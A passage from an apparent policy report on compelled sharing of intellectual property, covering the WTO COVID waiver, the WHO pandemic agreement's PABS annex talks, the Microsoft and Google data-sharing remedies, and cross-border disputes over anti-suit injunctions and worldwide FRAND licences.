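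In February 2024, the TRIPS Council gave up trying to agree on an extension. According to Knowledge Ecology International's *WTO charts a course for addressing the role of IP*, a draft of the Council's report called the discussions "exhausted". Some members objected, and the final version said only that "consensus could not be reached". The ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi ended a few weeks later without an extension.

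### Why no country seems to have used the decision

The clearest statement on whether countries used the decision comes from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an industry lobby that opposed it. In March 2024, BIO said that countries had never used or needed the decision (Bio.News' *WTO Ministerial ends, no expansion of COVID IP waiver*). BIO had an interest in saying so, but a government that used the decision had to tell the WTO which company it had licensed, for which product and for how long, so a licence would have been hard to miss. Later use is unlikely because demand for COVID-19 vaccines has fallen so far.

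BIO's explanation is that supply was already ample. Manufacturers produced more than 11 billion doses in 2021. By July 2022, when Mercurio and Upreti finished their article, nearly 60 per cent of the world's population was fully vaccinated and forecasts put that year's supply at 16.7 billion doses. Some developing countries were throwing away expired vaccine, and new factories could not find customers. However, these world totals hide large differences. BIO's own article quotes a 2022 WHO figure that African countries had received only 40 per cent of the doses needed to vaccinate 70 per cent of their people.

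Critics blame the text of the decision. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute, predicted within days that the decision was so narrow it "might well prove unusable". The decision did not help manufacturers obtain know-how, and five years is a short time to build a vaccine plant and recover the cost.

The waiver's timing is probably enough to explain why it was not used for vaccines. By June 2022 factories lacked orders, so even a generous waiver would have come too late. This does not show that the sponsors were wrong in 2020, because the shortage was worst in 2021, while the proposal was still being negotiated in Geneva. At least one country, Bolivia, wanted a licence then, but Canadian officials did not answer its request. It is much less certain that the original waiver would have produced many more doses in 2021, since a factory that was free to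 use the patents but lacked the know-how might have needed a year or more to start production.

The case for a waiver was stronger for treatments than for vaccines, but the WTO's decision covered only vaccines. Pfizer had allowed generic companies to make its COVID-19 pill Paxlovid for many poorer countries through the Medicines Patent Pool, but had left out nearly all of Latin America. Campaigners asked Chile and the Dominican Republic to license imports of the generic version. An export waiver could have helped, because other companies were already preparing to make the pill and some patients had no affordable supply.

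The threat of a waiver might still have pushed companies to share voluntarily, but the evidence for this is weak. Mercurio and Upreti point to more than 300 partnerships to expand vaccine production. The waiver's sponsors complained in 2024 that there had been very few voluntary licences, and none for the vaccines that rich countries used most (Third World Network). Both claims can be true, because a company can hire another firm to make its vaccine without giving that firm a licence or control over where the doses go.

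### The influenza bargain of 2011

The waiver dispute began after the crisis had started, when companies already had their products and rich countries had placed their orders. For influenza, WHO members had tried to agree on terms before a crisis. Vaccine manufacturers need recent virus samples, which national laboratories collect and share through a WHO network. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might be unable to get or afford.

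The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO members adopted in May 2011. It works as follows:

1. A national laboratory sends samples of influenza viruses with pandemic potential to the WHO network.
2. A company that wants those samples signs a contract with WHO.
3. If the company makes vaccines or antiviral drugs, it chooses at least two of six commitments. It can donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices. Two similar options cover antiviral drugs. The last two are licences to manufacturers in developing countries, either on fair and reasonable terms or free of royalties.
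4. Companies that use the network also make annual payments towards preparedness. WHO members set the total at half the network's running costs, or about $28 million a year.

As with a FRAND promise, the company accepts a duty before anyone knows what its product will be worth, in exchange for something it needs. The duty is more specific than FRAND's, since WHO can check whether the company has provided 10 per cent of its output. Several large manufacturers have signed contracts that would together give WHO hundreds of millions of doses in a pandemic.

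No influenza pandemic has yet tested the contracts. A government could keep the doses for its own people. In 2021 India held back exports by the Serum Institute, the main supplier to the international vaccine programme COVAX, and a contract between WHO and the manufacturer would not by itself have prevented that. The contracts also apply only to physical samples, so a company that works only from a virus's published genetic sequence does not have to sign one. mRNA technology has made this gap more serious. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine without a sample, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020.

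### The Pandemic Agreement and the 20 per cent target

The WHO Pandemic Agreement of 20 May 2025 extends the approach used for influenza to other pathogens. Article 12 provides for a pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system, in which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential, and participating manufacturers would share what they develop.

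In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease as it produces them. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for WHO at affordable prices. The agreement allows some flexibility on the affordable portion, depending on the manufacturer's type and capacity.

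Governments have therefore agreed on a quantity, which the WTO talks never came close to doing. But the 20 per cent binds only manufacturers that sign contracts with WHO. The agreement also left the details of the system to an annex, which countries must adopt before they can sign or ratify the agreement.

Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time* (2026) argues that the annex is so difficult to negotiate partly because the agreement itself contains no firm duties to share intellectual property and know-how. Developing countries are now trying to get some of that sharing through the annex, with proposals that include licences for their manufacturers and payments based on a percentage of revenue.

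### Why the talks ran over

The annex was due at the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members, in May 2026. The working group met in March without reaching agreement, then met again from 27 April to 1 May. At the end of April its 17-page draft still had 450 pairs of square brackets marking unsettled wording. On 1 May the group agreed to ask for more time (WHO (2026)).

The Assembly extended the talks by a year. Members could adopt the annex at the next Assembly in May 2027, or at a special session in 2026 if they finished early. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, say one of the main reasons for the delay was that developed countries were reluctant to accept binding contracts at the moment of access. They write for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, but other accounts also describe contracts as a major issue in the dispute. The Assembly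 also gave the working group the task of developing "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, thinks this makes it harder to fall back on voluntary commitments.

Negotiators have since held three formal meetings. In July they compared an African and a European model of the system. In September they moved closer to agreement on which pathogens it should cover by combining a list of known pathogens with criteria for new ones. Before the November meeting, a UN declaration urged them to finish, and Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who had co-chaired the last stage of talks on the main agreement, was in line to become co-chair again, according to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026). The meeting ended on 13 November without a finished text. Members said they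 were aiming for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)), so a special session in 2026 is unlikely.

### Contracts, timing and genetic data

In December 2025 more than 80 countries, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that companies would have to sign before receiving a pathogen or its genetic sequence. They want to avoid bargaining over doses in the middle of a pandemic, when poorer countries have the least power. The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised the proposal as a "transactional approach". Indonesia answered that it was not odd for each side to want to know what the other had promised (Cullinan's *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026)).

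According to Buder, the EU's own model includes binding contracts, although news reports sometimes describe the EU as opposing contracts altogether. Buder says the EU does not want every user to accept the full set of duties from the first stage of research. A university laboratory studying a virus may never sell anything, and a small company might avoid the system if a research project could commit it to giving away a fifth of its future output. This concern is reasonable for laboratories and small firms, but it is a weaker argument for sparing large manufacturers, which have signed similar contracts for influenza.

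Governments also disagree about when the duties should begin. Many developed countries want countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Others want to assess the risk first, because a new virus found in a remote animal population may threaten nobody. Developing countries also want vaccines and treatments during outbreaks smaller than a pandemic. Some developed countries have asked for pathogens that could cause such outbreaks but refuse to promise products until there is a pandemic. The African countries add that signing a contract after a company has developed and patented its product is too late, because the company already has what it needs.

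Control of genetic data is probably the hardest issue. Under the African countries' "federated" model, samples and data would stay with national or regional institutions. A manufacturer would have to sign a data agreement with the institution and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. The EU's "hybrid" model would build on existing laboratories and databases, with an open route to some data and a closed route for users that accept binding duties. Pakistan and other critics think the open route would let companies take the data and avoid the obligations. Both models would attach a permanent identifier to each sample and its sequences so that officials could trace their use, but the identifier alone would not oblige anyone to pay.

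James Love, whose royalty guidelines the WTO cited in its 2022 decision, thinks that tying benefits to access is a mistake. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), he argues that it gives countries little reliable leverage, because a company can often get the same pathogen or sequence elsewhere. He adds that proving which sequence went into which vaccine may be impractical, and that restricting data would slow the research everyone needs in a pandemic. He would have governments impose benefit-sharing duties when a company seeks approval to sell its product. Pakistan replies to the first point that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as getting it quickly, lawfully and traceably through an agreed system.

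Moderna's experience supports Love's argument about leverage, as does the recent conduct of the United States, which left WHO in January 2026 and has been arranging its own pathogen-sharing deals with some African countries. Those deals would give companies another source. But Love's alternative depends on the countries with the largest markets. If a poor country refuses to approve a vaccine until the manufacturer promises doses, it mainly harms its own patients, and the manufacturer loses few sales. The EU could make such a threat credibly, but would have to use it to benefit people elsewhere. Similarly, few countries control an input that a leading AI developer could not get elsewhere, but a large market such as the EU could make access to its customers conditional on sharing abroad.

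## Can a company be made to hand over know-how and data as well as patent rights?

Governments have clear powers to license a patent, but very little power to make the owner teach anyone how to use the invention. Competition authorities have come closest, by winning orders that required Microsoft and Google to give rivals technical information or data, although neither company had to reveal the source code or algorithms behind its products.

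### Why a patent licence may not be enough

The value of a patent licence alone depends on how easily another company can copy the product. An HIV drug such as efavirenz is a small molecule that a competent chemist can identify and make. A generic manufacturer must then show regulators that its pill puts the same amount of the drug into the blood as the original, which usually takes only a small study.

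Vaccines are harder to copy. To make an mRNA vaccine, a manufacturer produces the mRNA from a DNA template, purifies it, and encloses it in tiny particles of fat. The patents may describe these steps without giving the mixing speeds and quality tests that keep batches consistent. Regulators assess the manufacturing process as well as the product, so a company that works out its own process generally has to run new clinical trials.

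TRIPS does not settle whether a government can force a company to share trade secrets. Article 39 requires governments to protect them, under the name "undisclosed information", and the compulsory-licence rules in Article 31 cover only patents. TRIPS expressly forbids compulsory licences for trademarks but contains no such ban for trade secrets, so some lawyers argue that a government may order disclosure if it pays the owner and requires the recipient to keep the secret. Others reply that forced disclosure defeats the protection Article 39 guarantees. The WTO's 2022 decision on COVID-19 vaccines left the question open.

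Few governments have tried to make companies hand over know-how and data as well as patent rights. In 2021 Brazil's Congress voted to make owners of compulsorily licensed patents hand over know-how and biological material, but President Bolsonaro vetoed that part of the law.

### The mRNA hub in South Africa

Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents against other vaccine makers during the pandemic. They could therefore use the patents for free, without a compulsory licence or a court case. In June 2021 WHO and its partners chose a group of South African institutions to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach manufacturers in poorer countries to make it. Afrigen, a small Cape Town company, was to set up the production process.

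WHO asked Moderna to share its technology, and Moderna declined. Its chairman, Noubar Afeyan, said in October 2021 that the most reliable way to get good vaccines over the following six to nine months was for Moderna to make them itself. Afrigen decided to copy Moderna's vaccine because of the patent pledge and because so much information about the vaccine was public. Stanford scientists had already published its mRNA sequence, which they had determined from the residue in used vials.

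With help from researchers at the University of the Witwatersrand, Afrigen had made the vaccine at laboratory scale by early February 2022, less than eight months after WHO announced the hub. At that point, WHO expected clinical trials to start in late 2022 and approval to follow in 2024. Demand for COVID-19 vaccines fell in the meantime, and the hub turned to other diseases.

The programme has since signed up 15 manufacturers in countries including Argentina, Indonesia and Senegal, and Afrigen has trained their staff. In 2024 the Argentine company Sinergium took the lead on an mRNA vaccine against H5N1 bird flu. By 2025 no company in the programme had an approved mRNA vaccine. The hub did not add to the supply of vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic, but the trained staff and a process that members can adapt may be useful in the next pandemic.

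### What a willing owner can do

AstraZeneca's agreement with the Serum Institute of India shows how much faster a transfer can be when the owner helps. The University of Oxford, which designed the vaccine, sent Serum the biological starting material in May 2020. In June AstraZeneca licensed Serum to make a billion doses for low- and middle-income countries. Indian regulators authorised Serum's version in January 2021. Serum already had at least 40 million doses in stock by then, and it had made a billion by November.

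Serum therefore went from licence to authorised vaccine in about seven months, roughly the time Afrigen needed to make a laboratory sample. Know-how explains only part of the difference. Serum was already the world's largest vaccine manufacturer by doses, while Afrigen had never mass-produced a vaccine. AstraZeneca's vaccine also suited existing factories better, and AstraZeneca and Oxford ran the main clinical trials. Even so, the original target of 400 million doses by the end of 2020 proved far too optimistic.

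The comparison suggests that the owner's help matters most when the recipient is already capable. It also shows why an order would be a poor substitute for willing help, since a court can make a company hand over documents much more easily than it can make engineers answer a competitor's questions patiently and well.

### When a company must deal with its rivals

Under antitrust law, companies, even dominant ones, may generally choose their customers. The main exception is for essential facilities, which are assets that rivals need to compete and cannot reasonably build themselves.

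In the EU, a dominant company's refusal to license intellectual property is an abuse only in exceptional circumstances. The courts look for four:

- The input is indispensable for doing business in a neighbouring market.
- The refusal would eliminate effective competition in that market.
- The refusal prevents a new product that consumers want.
- The owner has no objective justification.

In *Magill* (1995), Irish and British broadcasters refused to license their programme listings to a publisher that wanted to produce the first weekly guide to all channels. No one else had the listings, so the broadcasters lost. In *Bronner* (1998), by contrast, a small Austrian newspaper could not make a larger rival deliver its papers through the rival's home-delivery network, because it could use the post or sell through shops.

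The CJEU relaxed the test for some digital platforms in February 2025. Google had refused to make an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for car displays. The court held that this refusal could be unlawful even if the app could survive without Android Auto, because Google had built the platform for other companies' apps to use. An AI model that a developer already opens to outside software companies looks fairly similar, though the court has not ruled on one.

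American law is stricter about when a company can be forced to share. In *MCI v AT&T* (1983), an appeal court required a monopolist to share a facility if a competitor could not practically duplicate it, the monopolist had denied access, and sharing was feasible. But the US Supreme Court has never endorsed this doctrine. In *Trinko* (2004), it warned that forced sharing can discourage both the monopolist and its competitors from investing, help them collude, and make judges act as central planners who set prices and terms.

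US plaintiffs therefore usually rely on *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of Aspen's four ski areas ended a joint pass with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that rival lift tickets even at full price. As Slawson explains in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a later court drew three requirements from this line of cases. The monopolist must have ended a voluntary and presumably profitable relationship with the rival. It must already sell the product to similar customers. And it must have given up short-term profit to harm competition, with no other conceivable reason.

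Slawson applies the test to a cloud company that stops renting computing power to its AI rivals. The company probably loses if it has spare capacity it could sell at a profit. It wins if it uses the capacity to improve its own model substantially, and probably even if the improvement is slight, because improving the model is a conceivable reason to stop renting. A developer that had never shared its model weights would be safer, because it would have no earlier relationship to end.

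### Microsoft and the price of interoperability

In 1998 Sun Microsystems asked Microsoft for the information Sun needed to make its server software work with Windows as smoothly as Microsoft's own did. Microsoft refused. In March 2004 the European Commission found that the refusal was an abuse, fined Microsoft €497 million, and gave it 120 days to supply its rivals with complete and accurate specifications for the protocols that office servers use to share files, run printers and manage user accounts.

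Microsoft had to disclose its protocol specifications, which set out the messages that two programs exchange, but not the source code that produces those messages. Rivals therefore still had to write their own software. Microsoft could charge for the information, but only on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

Microsoft and the Commission first fought over whether the information was usable. Neil Barrett, an independent computer scientist the Commission had picked from Microsoft's list, reported that programmers could not work from the documents. In July 2006 the Commission imposed a penalty of €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day for 187 days.

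The other dispute was about price. Microsoft offered one licence for the secret information and another for any patents that covered it, and lowered its charges twice.

| Period | Information licence | Patent licence |
|---|---|---|
| Until May 2007 | 2.98% of the rival's product revenue | 3.87% |
| From May 2007, for sales in Europe | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| From October 2007 | A single payment of €10,000 | 0.4% |

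For a rival with €10 million a year in sales, the information licence fell from €298,000 a year to €10,000 in total. The Commission held that Microsoft could charge for innovation in its protocols, but not for the value they had simply because most office computers ran Windows. It concluded that 166 of the 173 technologies in question were not innovative. In February 2008 it fined Microsoft €899 million for charging too much until October 2007. A court reduced this to €860 million in 2012, bringing Microsoft's total fines in the case to about €1.64 billion.

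The Commission's reasoning resembles the argument against hold-up in FRAND licensing. An AI developer ordered to share would face the same question of how much of its price comes from having a better model and how much from customers' difficulty in switching.

Rivals gained from the order, but late and unevenly. In 2004 Microsoft settled with two of its main opponents in the case, paying Sun $1.95 billion and Novell $536 million. The clearest beneficiary was Samba, a free program that lets Linux computers act as servers for Windows machines. Its developers could not have paid a percentage of revenue on software that anyone may copy for free, but a foundation acting for them paid the €10,000 in December 2007. In 2012, 14 years after Sun's request, the developers released a version that could replace Microsoft's server for managing users. By then Microsoft had long dominated that market, and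 much of the industry was moving to the cloud.

### Google's search data

The American case against Google took a different legal route. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, mainly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Because the violation was exclusive contracts, the court did not have to decide whether Google already had a duty to share its data. Sharing became part of the remedy because those contracts had brought Google users and their data. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes this scale as one of the "fruits" of the violation that the remedy had to take away.

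The *Final Judgment* of the US District Court for the District of Columbia (5 December 2025) requires Google to provide two kinds of data. One is a catalogue of the web pages in its search index, with each page's address, the times Google first saw and last visited it, and a spam score. The other is the American user data behind two systems, GLUE and RankEmbed, which learn from searches and clicks. Google must provide the user data at least twice, and the court will decide how often. Google does not have to hand over algorithms, ranking signals, finished language models or other trade secrets.

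Google can charge only marginal cost, the extra cost of supplying the data, so it recovers none of what it spent building the index and earns nothing from the data's commercial value. A patent owner receives much more under a FRAND licence, but FRAND licensors, unlike Google, have generally not broken the law.

Rivals can also show Google's search results to their own users under five-year contracts, at prices no worse than Google's other customers pay. In the first year they may use the results for up to 40 per cent of their American queries, and the limit then falls. Google argues in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that forced sharing will discourage competitors from building their own products. The falling limit is meant to prevent this, since a rival that does not invest will gradually lose its supply of results.

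AI companies can benefit too. By the time of the remedies hearing, chatbots had become a potential threat to search engines, and the court wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance to chatbots. To qualify, a company needs a plan to invest and compete in or with the markets for search or search advertising. It must also meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to US national security and requalify every year. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the court expected OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo to qualify easily.

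Recipients may use the data only for search, search advertising and AI products that answer users' questions, and they may not resell it. Before Google releases any user data, the government plaintiffs must decide how to protect users' privacy, and Google then has up to six months to build the necessary technology.

Google appealed the search monopoly ruling on 16 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026). In May Judge Mehta refused to suspend the data-sharing provisions, though Google can ask again. He said that sharing was still months away and nobody could yet point to concrete harm (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). The government has also appealed, because the judge still allows Google to share advertising revenue with Apple and other partners (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies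 Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Both sides asked the court to hear the appeals as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

The appeal will test how far a court can use a remedy to impose a duty that a plaintiff probably could not have established in a free-standing claim under *Trinko*. The conservative Washington Legal Foundation argues in *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) that forced sharing is not properly connected to the contracts the court condemned, and that the order reaches an AI market where nobody has proved a violation. Judge Mehta answers that courts should resolve doubts about a remedy against the company that broke the law.

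### The EU's duty without misconduct

The EU has imposed a similar duty on Google without first proving an abuse. Its Digital Markets Act requires the largest search engines to share anonymised data on searches, rankings and clicks with competitors on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Google has had to comply since March 2024, but its first offer found only one licensee, which bought a small sample. Google released only searches that at least 30 signed-in users had made in identical words, which removed between 90 and 100 per cent of distinct queries, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The data was on average four and a half months old, and a full quarterly set cost from €1.6 million to €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue.

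On 16 July 2026 the Commission replaced this offer with detailed instructions. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes the new price as the extra cost of sharing plus a reasonable return on the capital it requires. For instance, if sharing cost Google €5 million a year and tied up €10 million of equipment, an 8 per cent return would let it collect €5.8 million a year in total from all recipients. Google may charge an additional margin only in exceptional circumstances, such as when the recipient is a very large search engine.

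Providers of chatbots with search functions qualify for the data, but they may not use it to train general-purpose AI models. New entrants under two years old need more than €50 million in investment, and every recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. These conditions keep out companies that only want the data, but they also exclude the small local developers whom benefit sharing is often meant to help.

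Google challenged the order in court on 29 September and asked the court to suspend it, arguing that the order threatens users' privacy (The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026)). The Commission replies that technical safeguards and yearly audits protect users. Google's final prices are due in January 2027 unless the court intervenes.

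### Supervising a continuing duty

A patent licence needs fairly little supervision once the price is set, because the user already has the published patent. Orders to share information need much more, because the owner controls the quality of what it hands over and has an incentive to make it less useful. Microsoft's unusable documents and Google's heavily filtered data both appeared to meet the duty to share until someone with technical knowledge examined them.

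Giving such a person enough power is harder than finding one. In 2007 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's Microsoft decision, but annulled the part that made Microsoft pay for a monitor with independent access to its staff, documents and source code. The court held that the Commission could not delegate its powers of investigation in that way.

A US court can itself give outside experts access to a company's source code and employees. The US court order against Google sets up a technical committee of five experts. The federal government, a group of states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. The committee can inspect Google's source code and interview its employees, and Google pays for it. It reports to the government plaintiffs every three months for the first three years.

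Supervision has also led to disputes. The committee needs confidential information from Google's rivals, including their business plans, and Google wanted to see everything the committee had considered before making a recommendation. In an *Order* (2026) of 29 May, Judge Mehta limited Google's access mainly to material the committee had relied on, because rivals might otherwise refuse to cooperate. Google has also complained that the government's proposed measures go further than the judge intended (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Courthouse News reports that the judge is wary of ruling on minor disputes but has agreed to hear significant objections.

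The Google judgment is due to last six years, but an earlier American case suggests that it could last longer. A 2002 settlement with the US government also required Microsoft to license protocols to its rivals, supervised by a technical committee. Most of the settlement was due to expire in 2007, but the court kept the protocol provisions in force until May 2011, largely because Microsoft was slow to produce documentation that other companies could use.

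## What happens when countries disagree about a compelled licence?

Patents are national, but a phone maker sells in dozens of countries and usually wants one licence for all of them. A court that sets the terms of a worldwide licence therefore prices patents granted by other countries, whose courts may object. Governments have similar disputes over medicines when one country compels a licence and the patent owner's home country responds with trade pressure. International law partly restrains these conflicts, but their outcome depends heavily on how valuable a market each side can close to the other.

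### How one lawsuit becomes several

A court can issue an anti-suit injunction, which forbids a company to start or continue a case in another country, and can fine the company if it disobeys. The injunction targets the company because a court cannot give orders to a foreign court. It works only against a company that has assets or does business in the court's own country, as nearly every large technology company does.

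The dispute between the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi and the American patent owner InterDigital followed the typical sequence. In June 2020 Xiaomi asked a court in Wuhan to set a worldwide royalty for InterDigital's patents. InterDigital sued Xiaomi for infringement in Delhi the following month. In September the Wuhan court ordered InterDigital to stop seeking a sales ban in India and not to seek one elsewhere, with a fine of 1 million yuan a day for disobeying. In October the Delhi court issued what lawyers call an anti-anti-suit injunction, which barred Xiaomi from enforcing the Wuhan order. A court in Munich then issued a similar order to protect German proceedings. The companies settled in 2021.

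Judges on both sides can believe that they are only defending their own territory. Comparative Patent Remedies' *China and ASIs* (2026) summarises a defence of China's anti-suit injunctions by Yao Jianjun, a former vice-president of a court in Xi'an. Yao discusses the 2020 case in which China's Supreme People's Court stopped Conversant from enforcing a German sales ban against Huawei. He argues that enforcing the ban would have forced Huawei to leave the German market or settle at a royalty 18.3 times the rate that a Chinese court had set, and that a Chinese court may prevent such harm to a Chinese company. A German judge could reply that the ban concerned only a German patent and sales in Germany.

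### The EU's case against China

The European Union took the Chinese injunctions to the WTO in February 2022 (dispute DS611). It challenged five orders from 2020 and what it said was an unwritten policy behind them. The EU said the courts had threatened fines of 600,000 to 1 million yuan a day. Lewis Silkin's *WTO rules in favour of China in EU patent enforcement complaint* (2025) puts the daily fines at more than €130,000, so defying an order for a month would have cost a patent owner about €4 million.

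The first-instance WTO panel gave its report to the two sides in February 2025. It accepted that the policy existed and that the Supreme People's Court had promoted it, but rejected most of the EU's claims. In its view, TRIPS requires each country to protect patents within its own legal system, and the EU had not alleged that Chinese patents lacked protection. The EU won mainly on transparency, because China had not published the Wuhan court's decision in the Xiaomi case or supplied information the EU had requested.

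The EU appealed. The WTO's regular appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments, but the EU and China had agreed to use arbitrators instead. On 21 July 2025 the arbitrators reversed the panel on the main point, in an award the WTO published as *China* (2025).

The award depends on the first sentence of Article 1.1 of TRIPS, which says that members "shall give effect to the provisions of this Agreement". The arbitrators reasoned as follows:

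1. To "give effect" to the agreement, a country has to do more than pass a law once. It has a continuing duty to keep the rules working.
2. TRIPS relies on a separate system of protection in every member country. Those systems cannot work if members are free to frustrate one another's.
3. Each country must therefore apply TRIPS at home without frustrating the protection that other members give in their own territories.
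4. Article 28.1 entitles a patent owner to stop others from using the invention, and owners generally do this by suing. The Chinese policy allowed courts to forbid a lawsuit in the country that had granted the patent, and so frustrated that right.

The arbitrators accepted that a FRAND promise limits what the owner of an essential patent may do. But the Chinese courts had left the owner's foreign rights out of their analysis, which covered the effect of foreign proceedings on Chinese ones, the harm to the applicant, the balance of interests between the parties, the public interest and international courtesy. A court that considered the owner's rights and its FRAND promise might therefore still be able to issue an anti-suit injunction, though the arbitrators did not say so.

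The arbitrators also found that China's antisuit injunction policy interfered with patent owners' right under Article 28.2 to conclude licensing contracts. The EU lost on two other provisions, which concern injunctions and enforcement procedures, according to the findings reprinted in Comparative Patent Remedies' *WTO Arbitration Panel Finds China's Antisuit Injunction Policy in Violation of TRIPS* (2025).

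### The objection about national autonomy

Critics who speak for developing countries think the award takes away freedom that TRIPS left to national governments and courts. They read the agreement as requiring a country to offer patent owners a way to enforce their rights, but not as guaranteeing that owners will use it or that foreign lawsuits will never affect those owners. An anti-suit injunction binds a company and leaves the other country's courts open. They also fear that "frustration" is so vague that governments will use it to attack policies that break no specific rule, including price controls and compulsory licences. One of their examples is a cap on medicine prices that lowers what a company can charge abroad, because other countries use the capped price as a reference.

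Their textual argument is serious, since the panel had read the same sentence their way. The threat to medicine licences seems smaller. The arbitrators tied the new duty to particular TRIPS rights, and Article 28.1 gives an owner the right to exclude others but does not guarantee a high price. If India licenses a cancer drug for its home market, the owner can still sue in Germany over German sales. A compulsory licence would look more like the Chinese policy if the government also threatened to fine the owner for defending its patents abroad.

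Kluwer Patent Blog's *The WTO arbitration decision against China* suggests that the award could also prevent courts in Germany, Britain and the United States from issuing similar orders. If so, the injunction that stopped Motorola from enforcing a German sales ban against Microsoft would be harder to justify today.

### China's response and the second case

China told the WTO in September 2025 that it disagreed with the arbitrators, but that its Supreme People's Court had issued a notice on the matter. According to minutes quoted in Comparative Patent Remedies, the notice declared the policy withdrawn "to the extent it ever existed". The European Commission announced the withdrawal on 1 April 2026 and said that the notice was available online outside China. China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026) reports that a search of the court's websites two days later failed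 to find the notice, although the dispute was partly about transparency. It also reports that Chinese courts were still publicising their earlier injunctions, but identifies no new ones in patent-standards cases since the award.

On 7 April China issued regulations against what it considers unjustified foreign jurisdiction. ip fray's *China issues regulations countering foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) explains that the government can now forbid people and companies in China to carry out a foreign measure, including a court decision, and that anyone who needs to comply with a forbidden measure must ask for permission. The regulations do not mention patents specifically, but they could apply if an English court set a worldwide licence for a Chinese phone maker that had little business in England. The company would then risk an English sales ban if it refused the licence and Chinese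 penalties if it accepted.

Chinese courts may not need anti-suit injunctions to attract these cases. Rouse's *Chinese SEP practices under WTO challenge* reports that the courts apparently stopped issuing such injunctions after the EU complained in 2022, and turned to setting worldwide royalties without them. In 2023 a Chongqing court set worldwide terms for Nokia's patents at the request of the phone maker Oppo, although Nokia objected.

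The EU challenged that practice in a second WTO dispute, DS632. China blocked the EU's first request for a panel in February 2026, but a country can do that only once, and the WTO established the panel on 19 March. The EU argues that a Chinese court may not set binding terms for non-Chinese patents unless both sides agree. Without that agreement, it says, owners cannot enforce those patents in the countries that granted them or negotiate freely over them (*EU statements as delivered at the special DSB meeting, 19 March 2026*, EU diplomatic service (EEAS), 2026). The panel in the first dispute took 25 months to report, and at that pace this one would report in April 2028.

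The EU's position may be hard to reconcile with what European courts do. Kluwer Patent Blog's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel* points out that German courts will ban a company's products unless it accepts a worldwide licence, which has much the same effect as setting a worldwide rate. The article also asks why the FRAND promise does not count as consent, since the patent owner irrevocably agreed to license anyone using the standard.

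A broad ruling for the EU could also affect Britain. In Unwired Planet, the patent owner chose the English court and so accepted that the court would price its foreign patents. Tesla's case against InterDigital is closer to Oppo's, because the patent user went to court and the patent owner resisted. Britain has joined DS632 as a third party, along with the United States and at least 14 other WTO members.

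### London against Mannheim

The most recent conflict is between England and the Unified Patent Court (UPC), which 18 EU countries share. It concerns interim licences, under which a user pays to use a patent portfolio until a court settles the final terms.

The English Court of Appeal first backed an interim licence in October 2024, in *Panasonic v Xiaomi*. Both companies had promised to accept whatever terms the English court set, but Panasonic was also seeking sales bans in Germany and the Unified Patent Court. Lord Justice Arnold called this "indefensible" because Panasonic appeared to be using the bans to get more than the English court would award, according to Bird & Bird's *Court of Appeal grants interim licence in battle between Ericsson and Lenovo*. The court declared that a willing patent owner in Panasonic's position would grant an interim licence, but it did not forbid the foreign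 cases or order Panasonic to sign anything. Panasonic then granted the licence.

Amazon planned to ask for the same kind of declaration against InterDigital over patents used in video technology, but the UPC's Mannheim division stopped it from doing so.

| Date | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early September 2025 | London | Amazon challenges InterDigital's UK patents, asks the court to set worldwide licence terms and says that it will seek an interim licence |
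| 30 September 2025 | Mannheim | The court forbids Amazon to seek the interim licence, without hearing Amazon first |
| 20 October 2025 | London | Mr Justice Meade forbids InterDigital to obstruct the trial on the final terms |
| 22 December 2025 | Mannheim | The court upholds its order and says that it also affects the final terms |
| 27 February 2026 | Mannheim | The court finds Amazon in breach |
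| 5 March 2026 | London | Amazon limits its English claim, as Mannheim required |

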